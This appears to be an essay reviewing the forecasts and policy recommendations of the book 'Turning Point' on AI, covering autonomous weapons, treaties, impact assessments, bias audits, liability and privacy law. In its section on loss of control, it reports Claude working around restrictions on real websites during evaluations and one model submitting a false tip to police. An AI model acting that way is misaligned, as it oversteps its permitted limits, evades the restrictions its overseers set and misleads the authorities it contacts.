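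Boyd thought orientation was the crucial stage. Johnson (2022) drew on him to argue that AI makes human judgment in war more important, because software copes badly with new and ambiguous situations. The doctrine of the Marine Corps, in which Allen served, similarly states that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" (quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*).

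Minab weakens two of Allen's ideas in particular. His plan for training commanders would teach them to be comfortable accepting a machine's suggestions at great speed, but they need at least as much practice in rejecting them. He also said at the 2021 event that AI for intelligence analysis was among the uses "that don't require us to have to debate the lethal dimension". If the analysis produces a list of buildings to bomb, it is already part of the decision to kill.

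Allen and Husain also wrote in 2018 that more precise autonomous weapons should reduce civilian casualties. One Tomahawk strike can't refute that, and a Tomahawk isn't the kind of weapon they meant. But greater precision doesn't protect civilians when someone has chosen the wrong building as the target.

### Could an algorithm obey the laws of war?

At the book's launch, Allen listed three legal tests that a commander must apply before using force. The attack must serve a legitimate military purpose (necessity), and the commander must tell combatants from civilians (distinction). Allen described the third test, proportionality, as using just enough force to accomplish the mission, though lawyers usually define it as a ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. "We are nowhere near an algorithm that can do that," Allen said, according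 to the Brookings transcript.

Allen was right in 2020, and the hardest parts of judging distinction and proportionality remain difficult. Software has become good at telling a tank from a tractor, but distinction can also depend on whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Proportionality is difficult because there is no agreed way to weigh children's lives against the value of destroying a radar station.

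A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply that people fail these tests too, and that an algorithm only has to do better than they do. Husain made a version of this argument in 2017, saying that a drone has no crew to protect and so can take more risks to confirm its target. Doing better than people is a reasonable standard, but showing that a weapon meets it requires evidence from real battlefields, which armies rarely publish.

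The American Security Project distinguishes three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, as in the original Maven, software suggests targets and a person decides. With a human on the loop, the machine acts within set limits and a person can stop it, as with the Phalanx gun, which can automatically shoot at missiles approaching a ship. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. "Human control" can therefore mean anything from studying each target carefully to having a chance to stop the machine.

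American policy is looser than Allen's comments suggest. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every attack. Allen said in 2021 that the United States was not producing fully autonomous battlefield systems. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the country was testing fully autonomous weapons by March 2026, and Ryan said the military had used some of its new autonomous weapons in Iran.

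### Treaties and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

West and Allen wanted international law to set limits on military AI. Their March 2021 Brookings paper *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* called for people to make the final decisions on missile launches and drone attacks, and for countries to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. They also wanted protection for power grids and hospitals, more openness about how armies test AI weapons, and inspections to check that countries complied.

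The nuclear proposal has come closest to success. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though in a statement rather than a treaty.

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons have gone less well. Five years after West and Allen's appeal, there was no treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, and a group of government experts in Geneva was due to report to a conference in November of that year. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block its decisions. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

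Allen's theory helps explain why. If keeping a human in the loop slows an army down, every country has a reason to cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for permission to fire. West and Allen recognized that democracies might restrain themselves while their enemies did not, and they proposed inspections, but did not explain how an inspector would check the software.

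In the United States, the AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit instead. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Maven was reportedly using Claude at the time.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

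West and Allen were right that government would matter, but they mostly imagined it restraining companies. In this case, the government punished a company for asking for human control over weapons.

### Were fears of losing control "vastly overblown"?

In July 2020, one of the authors said on the podcast that a malevolent machine was generations away. He also called the fear of robots enslaving humanity "vastly overblown". At the launch, one of the authors said the book was optimistic because "humans are still in charge of the technology". He meant that people had always dealt with the problems of new technology through laws, policies and regulations.

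This is control through law, as distinct from technical control, which means getting a system to do what its makers intend. The law can punish companies for what their software does, which gives them a reason to improve it. But if they don't know how to make it reliable, a legislature can only order them to stop using it.

Two weeks after the appeals court worried about Anthropic's influence over its models, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes how Claude, during tests and internal work, took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

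The 2020 remark holds up fairly well in these cases if it is only about robots that want to enslave people. Nothing in them shows malice or a plan to take over. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police site marked the false tip as spam. People could still intervene, and Anthropic did so by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The remark can't be tested as a forecast yet, because the generations it refers to haven't passed.

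A machine can escape control without being malevolent if it pursues a task in a way its makers didn't want and fails to stop when it should. Claude did that on a small scale. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and a similar delay would matter far more with a system that could do serious damage.

West also misjudged the timing. In a Reddit question session about the book, he gave the slow development of AI as the reason not to worry, agreeing that it would be "a long time" before general AI could perform well across a large variety of tasks. ChatGPT soon did this, if unevenly, so that forecast is *not borne out*.

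Someone in the same session asked West how developers could keep a sophisticated AI system's goals aligned with those of its creators. He recommended building ethics into the design, hiring ethicists and setting up internal reviews. An ethicist could have told Anthropic that Claude shouldn't send false murder tips to the police, but the company already knew that and needed a way to make Claude stop.

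## Which of the policy recommendations were adopted, and did they fit generative AI?

The book ends with about 20 policy recommendations, judging by the list in Hemphill's review for the Cato Institute. Most are for the US government. Eight of the more specific ones follow.

| Recommendation | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restore the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Not adopted. House members introduced a new bill in October 2026 |
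| Advisory boards for federal agencies | Partly adopted. Agencies must have AI boards, but made up of their own officials. Homeland Security created an outside board in 2024 and dismissed its members in January 2025 |
| AI impact assessments | Adopted for federal agencies in 2024 and kept in looser rules in 2025. The EU has postponed its version to December 2027 |
| Third-party audits for bias | Adopted in places, such as New York City for hiring software. No general federal requirement |
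| National privacy law | Not adopted. 22 states have their own |
| National research cloud | Partly adopted. A pilot, the National AI Research Resource, opened in January 2024 |
| Penalties for malicious use | Partly adopted. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish fake nude images of real people without consent |
| Less legal immunity for platforms | Not adopted. Section 230, the main source of that immunity, is still law |

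The adoption of a recommendation doesn't show that the book had any influence. Canada's government already required AI impact assessments when the book came out, and members of Congress had been trying for years to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

### A technology office for Congress

The OTA advised Congress from the 1970s until 1995, when the new Republican majority closed it. West told Fitch this was "stunningly poor judgment", because the internet was just taking off.

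On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to bring back Congress' technology expertise office as the Congressional Office of Technology. As Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks. It could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill doesn't specify any funding, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

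West overstated what Congress had lost when he said it had lacked "any clear federal contribution" to debates about digital technology. The Government Accountability Office has written technology assessments since 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology office in 2019. A draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would write that office into law.

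The advice suits generative AI well if the new office works quickly. The old office often took more than a year to finish a major report, and a report on language models would be out of date by then.

### Impact assessments

At the launch, West proposed "AI impact statements", modeled on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies have written since the 1970s. They would cover publicly financed AI that affected "large numbers of people, like millions of people", according to the Brookings transcript. The organization responsible would describe the likely harm and how to reduce it.

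The Biden administration introduced a version of impact assessments in a 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the memo that April but kept impact assessments. The new rules include similar elements but leave more to each agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. The privacy association IAPP wrote in *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that parts of the two memos "share the same DNA".

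Under the current rules, an agency must write an assessment before it uses "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

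The rules have large exceptions. They don't apply to the intelligence agencies or to small pilot programs, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, but they only have to document the assessment itself. By contrast, anyone can read an environmental impact statement and challenge it in court.

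West's proposal would have required assessments for software that affects many people, while the federal rules require them for software that helps make certain kinds of decisions. Software that helped decide parole for 500 prisoners would need an assessment under the federal rules but not under West's proposal. A government chatbot that explained tax forms to millions of people would need one under West's proposal but probably not under the federal rules, since it makes no decisions. The federal test is better for narrow AI, but West's has some merit for chatbots, because a small error repeated in millions of conversations can do a lot of damage.

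The EU's AI Act comes closer to what West and Allen wanted. Article 27 (published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) requires some organizations to assess a high-risk AI system before they first use it. The rule covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Their assessment must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must report the results to a regulator.

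Nobody has to do this yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for this class of high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Assessments of this kind don't work well for general-purpose models. An official can work out whom a parole tool might harm because it has a single use, but a chatbot's developer can't list everything people will do with it. A caseworker who pastes a benefits claim into a chatbot may not think of that as deploying a system. ChatGPT was also privately financed, so West's proposal wouldn't have covered its release. The EU dealt with general-purpose models by adding separate duties for their developers, who since August 2025 have had to document new models and publish a summary of the training data.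 Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks.

The same difficulty affects the book's distinction between horizontal rules, which apply to every industry, and vertical rules, which apply to one. West told Fitch that privacy needed horizontal rules, while problems specific to health care or transport needed targeted ones. But a single chatbot can give medical, legal and tax advice, and no single industry's regulator is responsible for it.

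### Audits for bias

New York City began enforcing a law in July 2023 that requires a yearly outside audit of automated hiring software. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the share for the most successful group. If the software passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

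In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. That doesn't prove the rest broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

The calculation also assumes a tool that does one thing. A recruiter can ask a chatbot to rank, summarize or reject applicants in many wordings, and each could produce a different ratio. Researchers can send a chatbot the same résumé under different names, but the results may not hold for another prompt or the next version of the model.

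West and Allen also wanted agencies to apply existing anti-discrimination law to algorithms. Most biased software does its harm through disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intends it. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

### Malicious use, liability and insurance

Fake nude pictures, which the book's first chapter mentions, became one of the most common abuses of generative AI. In Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026), West discussed people using Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women in photographs. He said there was no national law against this, which was only partly right. The Take It Down Act already made it a crime to publish such pictures and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. But the law is aimed at people who publish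 the pictures and sites that host them, not companies that supply the software. The EU has gone further, with a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

*Turning Point* also called for defining corporate culpability more clearly and reducing platforms' immunity. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Nicol Turner Lee, West's colleague at Brookings, said on the same podcast that Congress had "some appetite, but not a lot" to rewrite Section 230.

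Generative AI has made this recommendation less important. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, not from another user, so Section 230 may not protect the company. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't, but their view is not a court ruling.

Judges have been working out the rest from older law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

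Companies have both won and lost other cases over their chatbots' false statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A year later, OpenAI defeated a libel claim in Georgia from a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot made mistakes.

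West and Allen hoped that insurance would cover some of these risks, but insurers have been wary. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses in January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A few firms see an opportunity. Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pay out when a chatbot performs worse than promised.

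Insurers have good reason to worry when many customers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the total won't vary much. If all the businesses use one model with a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that hits everyone, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the flaw occurs. Insurance is therefore better suited to a hospital's scanning software than to a language model that half the economy shares.

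### Annotated code and ethics boards

West's idea that programmers should annotate their code makes sense for software with written rules. Suppose a bank's program rejects anyone whose loan payments would exceed a third of their income. The programmer can explain why the limit is a third, and a rejected customer can dispute the reason.

A language model contains no such line, because its decisions depend on its parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a training program called nanoGPT that can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code. A programmer could annotate all of it in a day, but the notes would explain only how the software adjusts the parameters, not what the model learned. The same annotated code would produce very different models if engineers trained one on cookbooks and another on court judgments.

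People make important decisions about a generative model when they choose its training text, tell human raters what to reward, and decide which requests it should refuse. Companies publish some of these decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, often with reasons, and are the nearest thing to the annotations West wanted. Both companies also publish system cards, which report how a new model did in tests of its abilities and risks.

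These documents have limits. A specification records only what a company intended, and Anthropic didn't intend Claude to work around restrictions on government websites. Companies are also secretive about their training data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

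The book's call for audit trails has held up better. A log of the pages an AI agent opened and the forms it submitted can show investigators what it did, even if nobody can explain why.

West and Allen also wanted companies to set up internal AI review boards. Hemphill doubted that Americans would trust companies to appoint the right people, and asked whether executives would treat such safeguards as more than "advisory". OpenAI's experience suggests that even formal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, its nonprofit board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

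### The forecast of a national privacy law

At the launch, one of the authors said the 2020 election would be crucial. If Democrats won the presidency, the House and the Senate, he said, "I think there will be a national privacy law". He added that there "could" be competition reform and anti-bias legislation, but that prediction is too weak to score.

Democrats won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They took control of the Senate, which was split 50–50, on 20 January 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris gained the tie-breaking vote. The best chance for a privacy law came in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on the bill, and Democrats lost their majority there that November, so the forecast is *not borne out*.

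*Turning Point* expected party control to break the deadlock over a federal privacy law, but Democrats disagreed about the bill. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, objected that it would override stronger protections in California, her home state. A later bill, which Cantwell wrote with a Republican, failed in 2024.

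The same disputes continued under Republican control. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes a House hearing in June on the SECURE Data Act. The bill would let people delete or correct their data and opt out of its sale, but it would also override related state laws and wouldn't let individuals sue. The House passed a children's online privacy and safety bill that month, but key senators already opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

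West and Allen wanted privacy law to move beyond notice and consent, in which a company publishes a policy and the user clicks "yes". They were right that this approach is weak. Cliff Bentz, a Republican at the hearing, admitted that he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes" automatically. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that companies could keep collecting whatever they liked as long as they disclosed it.

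Consent fits generative AI even less well. Developers train language models on text copied from across the web, including writing by people who never used their products or saw a policy. A right to delete data is also hard to apply after training. A company can remove a person's name from a database, but what a model learned about that person is usually spread across many parameters, so the company can't locate it and delete it in the same way.

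The argument over state laws is partly about how much AI can be regulated without holding back innovation. In a 2023 review for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, Robles and Mallinson praised the book's scope but pointed out that it called for a balance between innovation and regulation without offering "a prescription for how to do this". That criticism is fair, since nearly everyone in the dispute claims to want balance. Their review doesn't raise generative AI either, although it came out the year after ChatGPT was released.

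West has since become more specific about regulation. In late 2025, Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, partly by threatening to withhold federal broadband money. On the February 2026 podcast, West said the order was narrower than many people realized, with exceptions for matters such as data-center permits. But he warned that if states had to wait three or five years to act, AI would be part of every online tool and "almost impossible to regulate".

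### The techlash

West and Allen based their chapter on the techlash partly on Brookings surveys from 2018. According to Hemphill's review, 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat positive about AI, 23 percent were not very positive, and 36 percent didn't know or didn't answer. People were more negative about particular technologies. Robots made 61 percent uncomfortable, and 61 percent of adult internet users said they were unlikely to ride in a self-driving car. On facial recognition, 42 percent thought it violated privacy and 28 percent did not.

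These figures hardly show a revolt against AI, since more people liked it than disliked it and more than a third had no opinion. By 2025, 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, according to a survey West cited in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025). The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't measure the change in opinion.

In that article, published in May 2025, West forecast that "the political tides will turn and people will demand action" as evidence of AI's harms accumulated. He expected regulation to follow, as it had with cars and television. He also pointed out that technology divided voters along party lines less than most issues did.

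The demand for action came within 18 months. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers. They sided against the industry on almost every measure, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Candidates of both parties also campaigned on AI in the midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

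West's forecast is *partly borne out*. The backlash is real, but national regulation has yet to follow. His 2025 article listed privacy, cybersecurity, secrecy and bias as the public's main worries, but the most successful protests were against data centers, which people can see much more easily than a biased algorithm. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

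The backlash also doesn't seem to explain the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.
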